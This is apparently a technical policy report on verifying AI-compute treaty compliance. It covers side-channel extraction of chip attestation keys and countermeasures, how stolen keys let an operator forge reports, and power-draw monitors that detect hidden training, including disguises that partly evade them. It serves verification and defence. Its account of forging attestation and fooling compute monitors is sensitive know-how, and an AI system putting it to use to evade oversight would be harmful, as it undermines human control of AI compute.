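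For a treaty, the verifier's own laboratory should attack chips drawn at random from those delivered. It should have access to the source code and to sample chips whose keys it knows. The operator's side could appoint another laboratory to check for back doors. Such work is available commercially. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) reports that a client asked the security company NCC Group to duplicate the EUCLEAK attack in late 2024. The tests need repeating as attacks improve, and the verifier should know in advance how it would replace a key if an attack succeeded.

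### Constant-time code

A manufacturer can remove the kind of leak that EUCLEAK exploited by writing code that performs the same steps whatever the secret is. The chip can compute the inverse of k as k to the power n − 2, modulo n, instead of dividing repeatedly. In the small example, 5¹⁷ leaves remainder 4 when divided by 19, and 4 is the inverse of 5. The exponent is public, so the number of multiplications doesn't depend on k. This method usually takes longer. The manufacturer can add it to deployed chips if the signing code is in firmware, but can't change code or circuits fixed at manufacture.

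Kario (2025) proposes two conditions for accepting that code has no timing leak. A statistical test must find no difference between the groups, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average difference must be shorter than one clock cycle. If the interval is wider, the tester must collect more data, so a laboratory can't pass the code merely because it took too few measurements.

Constant-time code doesn't stop correlation attacks on power use or interposers that recognise repeated ciphertexts.

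### Masking

Masking splits each secret into random shares. Suppose a key byte is 9, or 1001 in binary. The chip picks a random byte, say 12 (1100), and stores 12 and 9 XOR 12 = 5 (0101). Next time it might pick 3 and store 3 and 10. Each share alone is a random number, and recovering 9 takes both. To combine the key with an input p, the chip can XOR p with one share and leave the other unchanged, because (p XOR 12) XOR 5 = p XOR 9. The AES table lookup is harder because its result depends on both shares. The chip needs a larger circuit and fresh random numbers to compute it without ever combining the shares.

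An attacker can still learn about a secret bit x when it is split into two shares, a and b, with x = a XOR b. Suppose the power rises by one unit for each share that is 1. The total is 0 or 2 when x is 0, because the shares match, and always 1 when x is 1, because they differ. The average is 1 in both cases, so a basic t-test detects no difference. But the variance is 1 when x is 0 and 0 when x is 1. Attackers can look for this difference, and so can testers, by squaring each reading's distance from the average and running the t-test on the squares.

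Noise makes a difference in spread much harder to detect than a difference in averages. If the noise has variance σ², the uncertainty in an average after n traces is σ/√n, while the uncertainty in a variance is about σ²·√(2/n). The number of traces needed therefore grows as σ² for an unmasked chip and as σ⁴ for one masked with two shares. Each further share multiplies the traces needed by roughly σ², so the total grows exponentially with the number of shares.

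Take a chip whose noise is a hundred times as strong as its signal and which gives up a key after 2,750 traces when unmasked. Ignoring constant factors, masking changes the attack as follows:

| Shares | Traces needed | Time at 100 encryptions a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no masking) | 2,750 | 28 seconds |
| 2 | 275,000 | 46 minutes |
| 3 | 27.5 million | 3 days |
| 4 | 2.75 billion | 318 days |

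This protection disappears without enough noise. On a very quiet chip, an attacker can see from one trace whether the total is 1, which reveals x. The calculation also assumes that each share leaks separately, but in a real circuit signals arrive at slightly different times, and a wire can briefly carry a value that depends on both shares. A faulty random number generator can also defeat masking. Laboratories therefore have to test the finished chip, even if the design is correct on paper.

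A manufacturer can add masking to signing code with an update, though this slows signing. Masking a fixed circuit requires a new chip. Masking does not protect against a voltage fault that skips a firmware check.

### Noise and shuffled operations

Designers can add noise with circuits that switch at random or by running other work at the same time. Noise increases the number of traces an attacker needs, but too slowly to be a strong defence by itself, so it is most useful together with masking.

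Shuffling randomizes the order of operations. AES handles each of its 16 bytes in much the same way, so a chip can process them in any order. At a given moment, the chip is then processing the attacker's chosen byte in only one trace in 16. The correlation falls to a sixteenth of its previous value, so the attack needs 256 times as many traces. An attacker who adds up the readings from all 16 moments can reduce this to about 16 times. Shuffling adds less overhead than masking, and a firmware update can often add it, but an owner with months to spare can usually collect 16 times as many traces.

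### Limiting how often a key works

A chip can use its permanent key less often by signing reports with temporary keys. The permanent key certifies a temporary attestation key, which signs a fixed number of reports. The chip then deletes the temporary key and makes another. If the permanent key signs once a day, an attacker would need more than 16 years to collect the 6,000 signatures recorded from the Titan. An attacker who extracts a temporary key can forge reports only until the verifier stops accepting that key.

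The chip has to enforce the limit with a counter that survives restarts and the owner can't reset. Goodwill and colleagues have testers collect only as many traces as such a limit allows, so an ineffective counter would also invalidate the leakage test. An owner could also use up the allowance and then claim the chip can't answer a challenge. The verifier needs a rule for this, such as treating the chip as unaccounted for.

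Limiting how many times a key can sign helps against attacks that need many signatures, but EUCLEAK needed only a few minutes of recordings, and TEE.fail recovered Intel's key from one signing operation. A chip that derives a key again after each restart may also expose its root secret, because the owner can restart it as often as they like. One restart a minute for 116 days gives about 167,000 recordings of the derivation.

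If a deployed chip has a protected counter and firmware that can create new keys, the manufacturer can add such a limit with an update. Otherwise, the limit requires new hardware.

### Memory protection

To resist the published bus attacks, a server chip needs both randomised encryption and an integrity tree, and both require new silicon.

A designer could reduce the overhead by protecting only the most sensitive data this way. Signing keys take up a few hundred bytes and could stay on the chip. Keeping them there would stop an attacker from stealing the attestation key as in TEE.fail, but not from replacing a measurement as in DDRop. The page tables and launch records would also need protection against rollback, and so would any customer's program that handles secrets. Even a tree over all memory would not reduce the processor's own emissions.

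### Enclosures that respond to tampering

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish tamper-evident measures, which let an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply, from tamper-respondent ones, which react to it, for example by deleting keys. A tamper-respondent enclosure might have a fine mesh of wires in its walls. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties, and a sensor then erases the key the chip needs to start. Another design broadcasts radio waves inside the case and watches for changes in how they reflect. Some hardware security modules already delete their keys in response to tampering.

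An enclosure around the whole server would keep coils and interposers away from every chip inside. Few other measures can protect deployed accelerators from an owner with laboratory equipment. AI servers are harder to enclose than security modules because each accelerator gives off hundreds of watts of heat, and the cooling openings must not let a probe in. The enclosure's sensors also need power during shipping and outages, or the owner can switch them off.

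False alarms could be expensive too. The 10,000 accelerators in the example would fill 1,250 servers, at eight per server. If each server's enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, the data centre would have about 125 a year, or one every three days. Each might require an inspector to visit and install new keys. Routine repairs would also need supervision.

An owner who extracted a key before the enclosure was installed can keep using it afterward. The verifier would therefore have to inspect the server, close the enclosure, and only then have the chips generate new attestation keys. This isn't enough if the chips derive all their attestation keys from one permanent secret and the owner already has that secret.

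### Keys derived from physical variation

Tiny manufacturing differences make each memory cell tend towards 0 or 1 when it receives power. The pattern across many cells differs from chip to chip, and a chip can turn its pattern into a key. Engineers call such a source of keys a physical unclonable function, or PUF. The key doesn't exist while the chip is off, so an attacker can't read it from fuses.

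A cryptographic key has to be exactly right, but the cells don't always start in the same state. If each of 256 cells had a 5 per cent chance of changing, about 13 would be wrong at each start. The chip stores helper data to correct them. Suppose three cells read 1, 0, 1 at the factory and the key bit is 1, repeated as 1, 1, 1. The helper data are the XOR of the two, 0, 1, 0. If the third cell later changes, the cells read 1, 0, 0. XORing them with the helper data gives 1, 1, 0, and the majority is still 1. A real design needs a stronger code, and if the cells start as one value more often than the other, the helper data can reveal part of the key.

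Karimian (2026), in *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust*, lists unstable readings, exposed helper data and side channels among the weaknesses of physically unclonable functions (PUFs). Some PUFs return a response to each challenge, and an attacker who has seen enough responses may be able to predict others. Once a chip has used its PUF to reconstruct an ordinary signing key, it can leak that key through its emissions like any other chip. A PUF mainly makes it harder for an attacker with a microscope to copy a stored secret.

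O'Gara and colleagues describe designs in which the enclosure itself is the PUF, and the key comes from its manufacturing variations. Opening the enclosure changes the readings, so the chip can no longer derive the key. These designs need no battery while the system is off. By contrast, a PUF built from a chip's own memory cells doesn't protect the rest of the chip from tampering.

### Open designs and post-quantum signatures

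Outside researchers can examine countermeasures more easily if the manufacturer publishes the circuit. The OpenTitan project, which Google helped start and the non-profit company lowRISC maintains, publishes the circuits of its root-of-trust design and tools for measuring their leakage, so other laboratories can repeat the tests. The design's AES circuit uses masking with two shares.

The hardware specification for Caliptra, which companies build into larger processors, reports t-tests of its ECDSA circuit. One signature produces a trace of about five million points, and at a threshold of 4.5 a chip without leaks would give about 34 false alarms. The developers therefore raised the threshold to 7, and found no dependence of the traces on the private key after 20,000 signatures. By the formula for N, a test of that size has an 80 per cent chance of catching a leak only if d is at least about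 0.11. The result is useful evidence that the circuit resists an attacker with a few thousand traces, but not that it resists an owner with millions.

How much a finished chip leaks also depends on its layout, manufacturing process and power supply, which each company using an open design chooses for itself. The verifier therefore still needs measurements of the actual product.

Attestation is also moving to new signature methods, because a large quantum computer could calculate an ECDSA private key from the public key. NIST standardised one replacement, ML-DSA, in 2024, and Caliptra's second version includes a circuit for it called Adams Bridge. The central step of an ML-DSA signature is

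z = y + c·s

Here, s is part of the private key, y is a new secret for each signature, and anyone can work out c and z from the signature. All four are long lists of numbers in practice, but single numbers show the problem. If s = 3, c = 4 and y = 11, then z = y + cs = 23. An attacker who learns y can compute s = (23 − 11)/4 = 3, so y needs as much protection as the nonce in ECDSA.

ML-DSA also leaks in a way that ECDSA's nonce does not. The chip multiplies the same s by a new, known c in every signature, so an attacker can use correlation analysis, which requires a constant secret and changing inputs. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh used this method in their attack on an early version of this circuit. The chip also discards results that would reveal something about s, so signing takes four or five attempts on average, and the chip has to keep the discarded values secret too.

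Some steps of ML-DSA are easier to mask with shares that combine by XOR, and others with shares that combine by addition. Converting safely between the two takes extra circuitry, which helps explain why masking makes Adams Bridge so much larger. Designers may want to mask only part of it. The verifier should find out which steps they left unprotected, and shouldn't assume that a chip resists electromagnetic probing because ML-DSA resists quantum computers.

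### Choosing measures for a particular attacker

| Measure | Attack it hinders | On deployed chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-time code | Timing, by software or from emissions | Yes, if the signing code is in firmware |
| Masking | Power and electromagnetic analysis | For signing software; fixed circuits need new silicon |
| Noise and shuffling | The same, but only by adding to the traces needed | Shuffling in software, sometimes |
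| Limits on key use | Attacks that need many signatures | Yes, if the chip has a protected counter |
| Randomised encryption with an integrity tree | Memory-bus attacks | No |
| Tamper-responding enclosure | All attacks that need a probe, coil or interposer | Yes, around a server |
| Key from physical variation | Reading stored secrets with a microscope | Only as part of an enclosure |

Constant-time code, current firmware and restricted counters may be enough against a company that attacks only through software. Defending against a group with coils and an oscilloscope also requires masking and key limits, and the verifier should ask for leakage tests that use at least as many traces as the group could collect. On existing servers, only an enclosure keeps such a group from reaching the memory bus.

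The operator in the example may also have help from a state laboratory, and might find a way through one enclosure after practising on others. The verifier would therefore have to inspect the enclosures and keep control of any spares. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying key parts of the design between chips, which offers some further protection because an attack developed on one type works on only a fraction of the fleet.

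## What one extracted key does to a fleet of chips

Countermeasures make a key harder to extract, but a determined owner may still succeed with some chips. The damage then depends on how many machines' attestations the owner can forge with a stolen key. A scheme's designers determine that number when they choose how chips get their keys and which keys the verifier accepts.

### Shared keys, individual keys and declared chips

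The damage is greatest when a whole group of chips signs with one key, or with keys that a verifier can't tell apart. With Intel's old EPID group signatures, a verifier couldn't tell which chip in a group had signed, so one who suspected a theft could do little except reject the whole group. Secret Network's shared master key carried a similar risk. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the WireTap researchers used a forged attestation report to join the project's test network and received the secret that its nodes share.

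*TEE Anchor* explains that AMD keeps a seed for each registered cloud company and uses it to derive the company's signing keys, called Versioned Loaded Endorsement Keys. Anyone who copied the seed could presumably sign for all of that company's machines. But AMD manages the seed itself, so measuring one server shouldn't reveal it.

In the usual design, each chip has its own key and the verifier accepts any key that the manufacturer has certified, so an attacker can pick whichever chip is easiest to attack, such as one in a second-hand server in a garage. The verifier may not notice that the machine is in the wrong place. For example, Google publishes the firmware of its TDX virtual machines but doesn't sign their reports, so anyone can run that firmware on their own Intel server and get a report that looks the same as one from Google's machines.

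The strictest design adds a list of declared chips and counts each report towards only one of them. An operator can then misuse a declared chip only by forging its reports, which requires that chip's key.

A list of keys achieves little unless the verifier also rejects more than 24 hours a day from any one chip. If the verifier only adds up the hours in the certificates, one listed key could sign for all 10,000 accelerators in the example. With the limit but no list, the operator needs one stolen key for each chip it hides, but it can take those keys from any certified chips, including old ones bought for the purpose.

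| Keys the verifier accepts | Extractions needed to hide 100 chips | Where the attacker can extract them |
|---|---|---|
| One shared by a group | 1 | Any chip in the group |
| Any certified chip's, with no limit on hours | 1 | Any certified chip |
| Any certified chip's, up to 24 hours a day | 100 | Any certified chips |
| Only a declared chip's, up to 24 hours a day | 100 | The misused chips themselves |

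### Hiding one per cent of the chips

The verifier could tolerate some doubt about a hundred chips under a limit of 10²⁵ operations, but less under a lower limit. Gloria Z uses the strict threshold of 10²⁴ operations from a treaty proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A hundred chips, or one per cent of the data centre, are enough to violate that limit. They perform 10¹⁷ operations a second at full speed, so they would reach 10²⁴ in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. At 40 per cent of full speed, they would take about 290 days.

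A hundred accelerators, at eight per server, occupy 13 servers. If the servers' main processors sign the certificates, the operator needs 13 keys. At the 15 minutes per key that TEE.fail reports, extracting them all takes a little over three hours.

If each accelerator signs for itself, the operator needs a hundred keys, and nobody has published a way to extract even one from an Nvidia data-centre GPU. If each chip took six hours of recording, as the Titan did, one set of equipment would need 25 days to record all hundred. A list of declared chips therefore multiplies the operator's work by 13 or by 100, which helps the verifier only if a single extraction is slow, expensive or easy to notice.

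### How many chips inspectors must examine

Inspectors could open chips or servers at random and look for signs of tampering. Let p be the share of chips that the operator has tampered with, and q the chance that an inspector recognises a tampered chip. Each inspection finds nothing with probability 1 − pq, so the chance that n inspections find at least one tampered chip is

P = 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the chips have been tampered with and inspectors always recognise tampering, they need 299 inspections for a 95 per cent chance of finding a case. If they recognise it one time in ten, they need about 3,000. To exceed the looser limit of 10²⁵ operations, the operator has to misuse a thousand chips for 116 days. That is 10 per cent of the fleet, so inspectors need only 29 inspections if they always recognise tampering, and 299 if they recognise it one time in ten.

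Opening a server exposes eight accelerators at once, but an operator can put all its misused chips in the same 13 servers. Even inspectors who never missed a misused chip would have to open about 260 of the 1,250 servers, roughly a fifth, for a 95 per cent chance of opening at least one of those 13.

These figures depend heavily on q, and some extractions leave nothing to recognise. An owner can remove a coil or an interposer within minutes, and a software attack doesn't touch the hardware. If inspectors recognised one tampered chip in a thousand, they would need about 300,000 inspections, or 30 for every chip in the building. Even that assumes that repeat inspections might catch what earlier ones missed, which they can't do if the attack left no mark.

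An inspector who arrives at a random moment is unlikely to catch the attack in progress. The operator needs about 195 minutes for its 13 servers, and 116 days have 167,040 minutes, so the chance is about one in 860. The operator could also extract the keys before it declares the servers, when nobody is inspecting them. Seals and tamper-responding enclosures help because they can record that someone reached the server, even if the attack left the chip unmarked.

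### Revoking a stolen key

A verifier can reject a stolen key only after it learns of the theft. A thief has no reason to disclose it, and the forged reports look normal. The verifier has to find out from a defector, published research, or other evidence that contradicts the reports.

The verifier may not know which keys to reject. The remedy after Foreshadow was to refuse older security versions, but that doesn't exclude the machines that TEE.fail affects. The verifier can either keep accepting all of these machines or reject them all.

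Revoking one chip's key is less drastic, but usually involves the manufacturer. *TEE Anchor* notes that someone must first report the compromise to the manufacturer, which may take time to update its revocation list. The organisation that manages the machine can withdraw its own approval sooner, which helps a cloud company that discovers an intruder. In the example, the managing organisation is the suspect, so the verifier needs its own list of revoked chips.

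Revocation also affects evidence the chips have already supplied. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes protected programs that build and audit a company's secret software, then sign the results. If the manufacturer revokes the firmware version the programs ran on, the old results fail verification, and the company has to repeat the work on an updated machine. Repeating a software audit is easy enough, but repeating a month of inference on 10,000 accelerators would occupy them for another month, so a verifier could ask for only a sample of the work to be rerun.

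A new key doesn't necessarily restore trust either. On Intel's servers, the owner can run an SGX factory reset, which gives the machine a new identity and makes endorsements of the old one useless. This protects a verifier from someone who stole the old key but no longer has the machine. An owner who still has the machine can attach the interposer again and would have the new key in another 15 minutes.

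### Noticing one key in two places

A verifier may be able to detect a stolen key if two machines use it at once. It could number its challenges, record which chip answers each one, and look for contradictions, such as more than 24 hours of work in a day or two locations at once for the same chip. Verifiers that check different data centres have to share these records, or someone could use the same key once in each without being caught.

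This works well if the thief and the owner are different people, because the genuine chip keeps signing reports and the thief can't stop it. But an owner who steals their own chip's key can hold back the chip's reports and send forged ones instead, so the verifier receives one consistent series.

Asking all 10,000 chips to answer in the same second doesn't help, because an ordinary computer can sign thousands of reports a second.

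A protected record inside the chip might expose the substitution. The chip could keep a running hash of every certificate it signs, much as it measures a virtual machine one page at a time, and the verifier could compute the same hash from the certificates it receives. If the operator replaced certificate 320 with a forgery, the two hashes would differ from that point on. An inspector would have to read the hash directly from the chip, because the operator could forge a signed reply sent over the network. The chip would also have to keep the hash where an interposer can't change it, which rules out ordinary memory modules on current servers.

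### Who keeps the list of approved machines

Unlike the verifier in the example, cloud customers usually trust the cloud company's building and want to exclude machines elsewhere. Rezabek and colleagues propose that cloud companies publish the identifiers of their processors. Each Intel processor has a Protected Platform Identifier, which appears in its attestation evidence, and changing it would require Intel's involvement. A customer would then check that the identifier in the evidence is on the company's list.

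*TEE Anchor* turns the list into certificates. The organisation that manages a machine signs its chip identifier, and the verifier compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. The check adds only a few milliseconds. It rejects a key stolen from an unlisted machine because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that machine's identifier. The organisation signs the identifier rather than the attestation key because the key changes with every firmware update.

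Intel has a similar mechanism, Platform Ownership Endorsements, but only for its own processors. *TEE Anchor* covers AMD's and Arm's as well.

*TEE Anchor* excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, and the operator in the example can reach all of them. If the operator signed the list, its signature would show only that each server was in a building where the operator could attack it. The verifier would have to compile the list itself, adding each server only after its own inspectors had closed the enclosure and the server had generated new keys.

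*Proof of Cloud* adds a report from the server's TPM, whose certificate comes from the cloud company. The verifier checks that this report matches the virtual machine's report, and so that both come from the same machine. A thief with only an Intel key can't produce the TPM's report. But TPMs can leak keys too, as TPM-Fail showed. The design also assumes that the data centre is neutral and would lose more from a damaged reputation than it could gain from an attack. A state that wants to hide a training run may weigh that loss and gain differently.

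The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate group of organisations, is building a shared register of machines and their locations. Members send people to confirm that a given processor is in a given company's building. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the two more automated levels of checking were not yet in operation, that the public register had no interface for queries, and that visiting each processor doesn't scale. For a treaty, though, visiting 1,250 servers in one building would be manageable.

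### What blockchain networks changed after TEE.fail

Several blockchain networks had let anyone with a valid attestation report join. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works for one such project, every network that published a response to the attacks already restricted its operators or began to. The four networks in the WireTap experiments moved to other arrangements or added lists of approved machines. BuilderNet already admitted only approved operators and network addresses.

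Secret Network now admits machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud without individual approval because Azure adds its own signature to the evidence. Other machines must be on a list or be approved by a network vote. Secret and three other networks also announced a joint Proof of Cloud effort.

Some of the underlying software still checks only the manufacturer's certificate. Automata's verification service, which runs on 11 blockchain networks, accepted a forged TEE.fail report on a test network. Several projects that use the service add their own checks.

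These networks needed to keep out strangers running servers at home, and a list of approved operators can do that. The networks now depend on those operators not to attack their own machines.

### Neutral hosts

Imamura recommends running sensitive checks on machines owned by a neutral party, such as a cloud company, that has no reason to attack either side. In the example, a neutral host could run the software that classifies the operator's workloads or reruns a sample of them. It couldn't run the 10,000 accelerators unless the operator gave up control of them.

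Finding a neutral host for two rival states may be hard. The US government can demand records from a company through a national security letter, which forbids the company to tell its customer. It issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* also suggests that a government could compel Intel or AMD to hand over chips' signing keys, but calls this speculative.

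If three hosts in different countries repeat the same calculation, one honest host is enough to expose a false result. But every host needs the developer's model to run the calculation, so any dishonest host can copy it.

### Timing a chip's reply

Location checks time a chip's signed reply, so they locate whatever holds the chip's key. Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

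Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler must perform a separate extraction for every chip they move. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. If each extraction took six hours, as it did for the Titan, 10,000 would take one set of equipment almost seven years, or a hundred sets 25 days. A hundred sets would cost about €1 million, while 10,000 accelerators cost about $300 million. If a method of similar difficulty existed for these GPUs, a large-scale smuggler could afford it, but someone with a handful of chips might not find it worthwhile.

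Nvidia already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that reports where its chips are. Infobae reports that Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 for customers who want to monitor their chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud companies outside the US to use the software, which covers more than 100,000 GPUs. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that the results will support audits by the US Commerce Department and that Nvidia will check customers' sites after delivery. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* cites a TechCrunch report that the software sends no data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled chips by itself.

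### Where the Chip Security Act stands

As of 3 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law. In March, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a version that doesn't require chipmakers to include location tracking or remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill contains the Act, but the two chambers still have to agree on a final text.

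Support for the chip bills has grown since. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cites a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed the bills for the first time. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an AI safety advocacy group estimated an up to 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

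The chip industry disagrees with the bill's sponsors about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster says that Nvidia, an association member, told him privately that it could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

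The committee's text would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. That mechanism could be periodic on-site audits instead of a signal. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic audits need not be random or at short notice, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors came. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. The figure of 299 inspections also holds only if the operator can't predict which chips the inspectors will choose. If the department chose signals instead, it would have to decide how well chips must protect the keys that the signals depend on.

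### Which proposals survive a leaked key

The verdicts below assume an owner like the operator in the example, who controls the declared chips and can extract keys from their servers with an interposer. They also assume the verifier uses a list of declared chips and limits the hours each chip can report.

| Proposal | Effect of leakage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workload certificate | Defeated | If the servers sign, 13 keys hide 100 chips |
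| Usage meter | Weakened | The owner can forge readings, but they must still agree with the building's power use |
| Attested location | Weakened | Each moved chip needs its own extraction, and no published attack obtains a GPU's key |
| Cap on cluster size | Defeated once a few accelerator keys leak | A few false identities can pass results between groups of chips |
| Offline licence or off-switch with a public key | Left standing | The chip holds no secret |
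| Off-switch with stored secrets | Weakened | Each extraction frees one block, and 100 chips have a million |
| Compliance lock based on certificates | Defeated | The verifier issues licences in exchange for false certificates |

The reliability of workload certificates depends on how easily the operator can attack an Intel server. If accelerators signed the certificates themselves, and each key took a week to extract, one team would need almost two years for a hundred chips. Leakage would then only weaken the scheme, unless the operator hired more teams.

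An off-switch that uses a public key still works after side-channel leakage, but it provides no evidence of what the chips run. To learn that, a verifier has to rely on one of the weaker proposals or on measurements from outside the chip.

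## Evidence that does not depend on secrets in the chip

A chip's current draw, which attackers record to extract keys, also varies with the kind of work the chip is doing. A verifier can clamp its own sensor to the power cable and learn about that work without relying on any key in the operator's chips. An operator who has extracted all of its chips' attestation keys can sign any certificate, but its accelerators still draw current differently when training a model than when answering queries.

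The verifier must control the sensor. Accelerators also measure their own power use, but those readings pass through the operator's software, which could invent them or replay old ones. A sensor that sends readings over a network also needs a signing key. That key is easier to protect than an accelerator's, because the verifier can design the sensor for security, seal its case and change the key at any inspection.

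### Recognising training from one chip's current

Ansari knew of no systematic tests of workload classification against operators who disguise their work, but researchers published several in 2026. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether an outside observer could tell what kind of work a single Nvidia H200 was doing. They used a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses changing current in a cable without cutting into it, and sampled it ten million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. They recorded each model ten times during inference and ten times under each of three kinds of training.

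A program first decided whether a recording showed AI work, and then whether that work was training or inference. It classified 97 per cent of recordings correctly, all from models that were not in its training data. Training is easiest to recognise when the chip updates the model's weights, which doesn't happen during inference. The chip spends most of this step moving data to and from memory, so its power draw dips briefly.

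When the researchers disguised the training, a program with no examples of that disguise still detected at least 99 per cent of it in three of four cases. In the fourth, it detected only 48 to 88 per cent, but an extra rule raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so the thousand-accelerator run in the example would take between 161 and 378 days instead of 116.

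An accuracy of 97 per cent is not enough by itself to monitor a data centre. The 10,000 accelerators would produce about 173 million five-second recordings a day. If none of them were training and the program mislabelled 3 per cent of the recordings as training, it would raise about five million false alarms a day. The verifier therefore needs a rule that combines many recordings. The experiment also covered only one chip.

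### Checking work against its declaration

A verifier can also look for any work the operator did not declare, without knowing what hidden training looks like. It records the chip's supply current during declared work, then flags anything unlike those recordings. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this in November with 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and idling.

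The monitor raised an alarm when three of five successive windows looked unfamiliar. On the test day, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of three seconds. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes. The check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of windows under every disguise Kimpson tried, but Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts the disguise to the detector.

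The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitoring 10,000 accelerators would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The rate for busy chips is uncertain, because the chip was busy for only half an hour of the test. A verifier looking for a training run of several weeks could investigate only alarms that persisted or appeared on many chips at once.

The check depends on good reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor signalled an alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle, so a verifier would quickly notice the mistake. But if the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording the reference, the monitor can miss hidden training and raise no alarms, so the absence of alarms does not show that the monitor is working.

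Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and spread them over several days, because a reference from a single session flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days. The verifier should also run known training periodically to check that the alarm goes off. Some of these tests should closely resemble declared work, because a partly spoiled monitor can still catch ordinary training.

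An alarm means only that the chip ran something undeclared. A scientific calculation that the operator forgot to declare would also set it off. Nuclear inspectors likewise treat anomalies as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of a violation. Kimpson's experiment used a small model, with 168 million parameters, and an operator serving many large models would have to declare far more kinds of work.

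### Finding a training rhythm in the building's power

Putting a probe on every accelerator requires access to all of them. A meter on the supply to a rack or a building is easier to install and guard, although it measures only the combined power use of many chips.

Large training runs have a rhythm in their power use that can survive this mixing. The chips compute together at high power, exchange results at lower power, and repeat the cycle about once a second. Inference serves many users' requests at irregular times, so it usually has no such rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated both and searched five-minute stretches of power readings for the rhythm.

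The frequency drifts when chips overheat or one of them slows the others down. A test for a fixed frequency caught 98 per cent of simulated runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23 per cent when the frequency drifted by about 0.4 cycles a second. The researchers therefore split each stretch into overlapping 16-second frames and looked for a strong frequency that moved only gradually from frame to frame. Each possible path through the frames gets a score:

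V = (total strength along the path − total frequency steps) / number of frames

A frequency's strength is how far it stands out from the others in its frame. If a rhythm has a strength of 3 in each of three frames and moves by one step once, its score is (9 − 1)/3, or about 2.7. A path through random peaks of the same strength that moved four steps each time would score (9 − 8)/3, or about 0.3.

When the operator hid nothing, this method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs and raised false alarms in 1 per cent of the stretches without training. The strongest disguise escaped detection in up to 73 per cent of five-minute stretches, but a test that combined a day's readings caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs, with about one false alarm per thousand days of monitoring. Longer monitoring would not have helped detect some of the rest. In small training experiments, disguises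 of this kind required 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same result. Even at the low end of that range, the 116-day run would take 224 days.

The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. A meter that averages over a full second blends the high and low parts of a one-second cycle, and in the simulation this reduced detection to about a third. Equipment that smooths a data centre's power use to protect the grid could also remove the rhythm, so the meter has to be between that equipment and the chips.

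These results come from a simulation that nobody has yet checked against a real data centre. The training run accounted for 90 per cent of the AI work's peak power in the main tests, and at least 20 per cent in every test. The hidden run in the example would use only a tenth of the accelerators, so a single meter for the whole building might not detect it. Some legitimate work, such as processing queries in large batches, is also regular enough to trigger a false alarm.

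### How much computation a power reading can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a chip's total energy use puts an upper limit on how much computation it can have done. The limit is loose because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, none of which a power meter measures.

Suppose an operator declares 100 operations, and each could honestly use between 1 and 2 units of energy. The verifier has to accept any total up to 200. If the declared work actually used 100, the operator has 100 units left. If hidden operations can cost as little as half a unit each, that is enough for 200 of them. In general,

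hidden work ≤ ((r_high − r_low) × declared work + spare overhead) / r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. Spare overhead is the uncertainty about how much energy the chip uses for anything other than computing. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements of these quantities on Nvidia A100 accelerators. A declared operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and a hidden one as little as 0.51. The worst case occurs when declared work fills 42 per cent of the chip's capacity. The energy total then leaves room for hidden work equal to 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16 times the chip's full capacity, where 0.26 accounts for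 overhead. The result can exceed 1 because the paper counts capacity in the declared number format, and the chip can run some simpler formats twice as fast.

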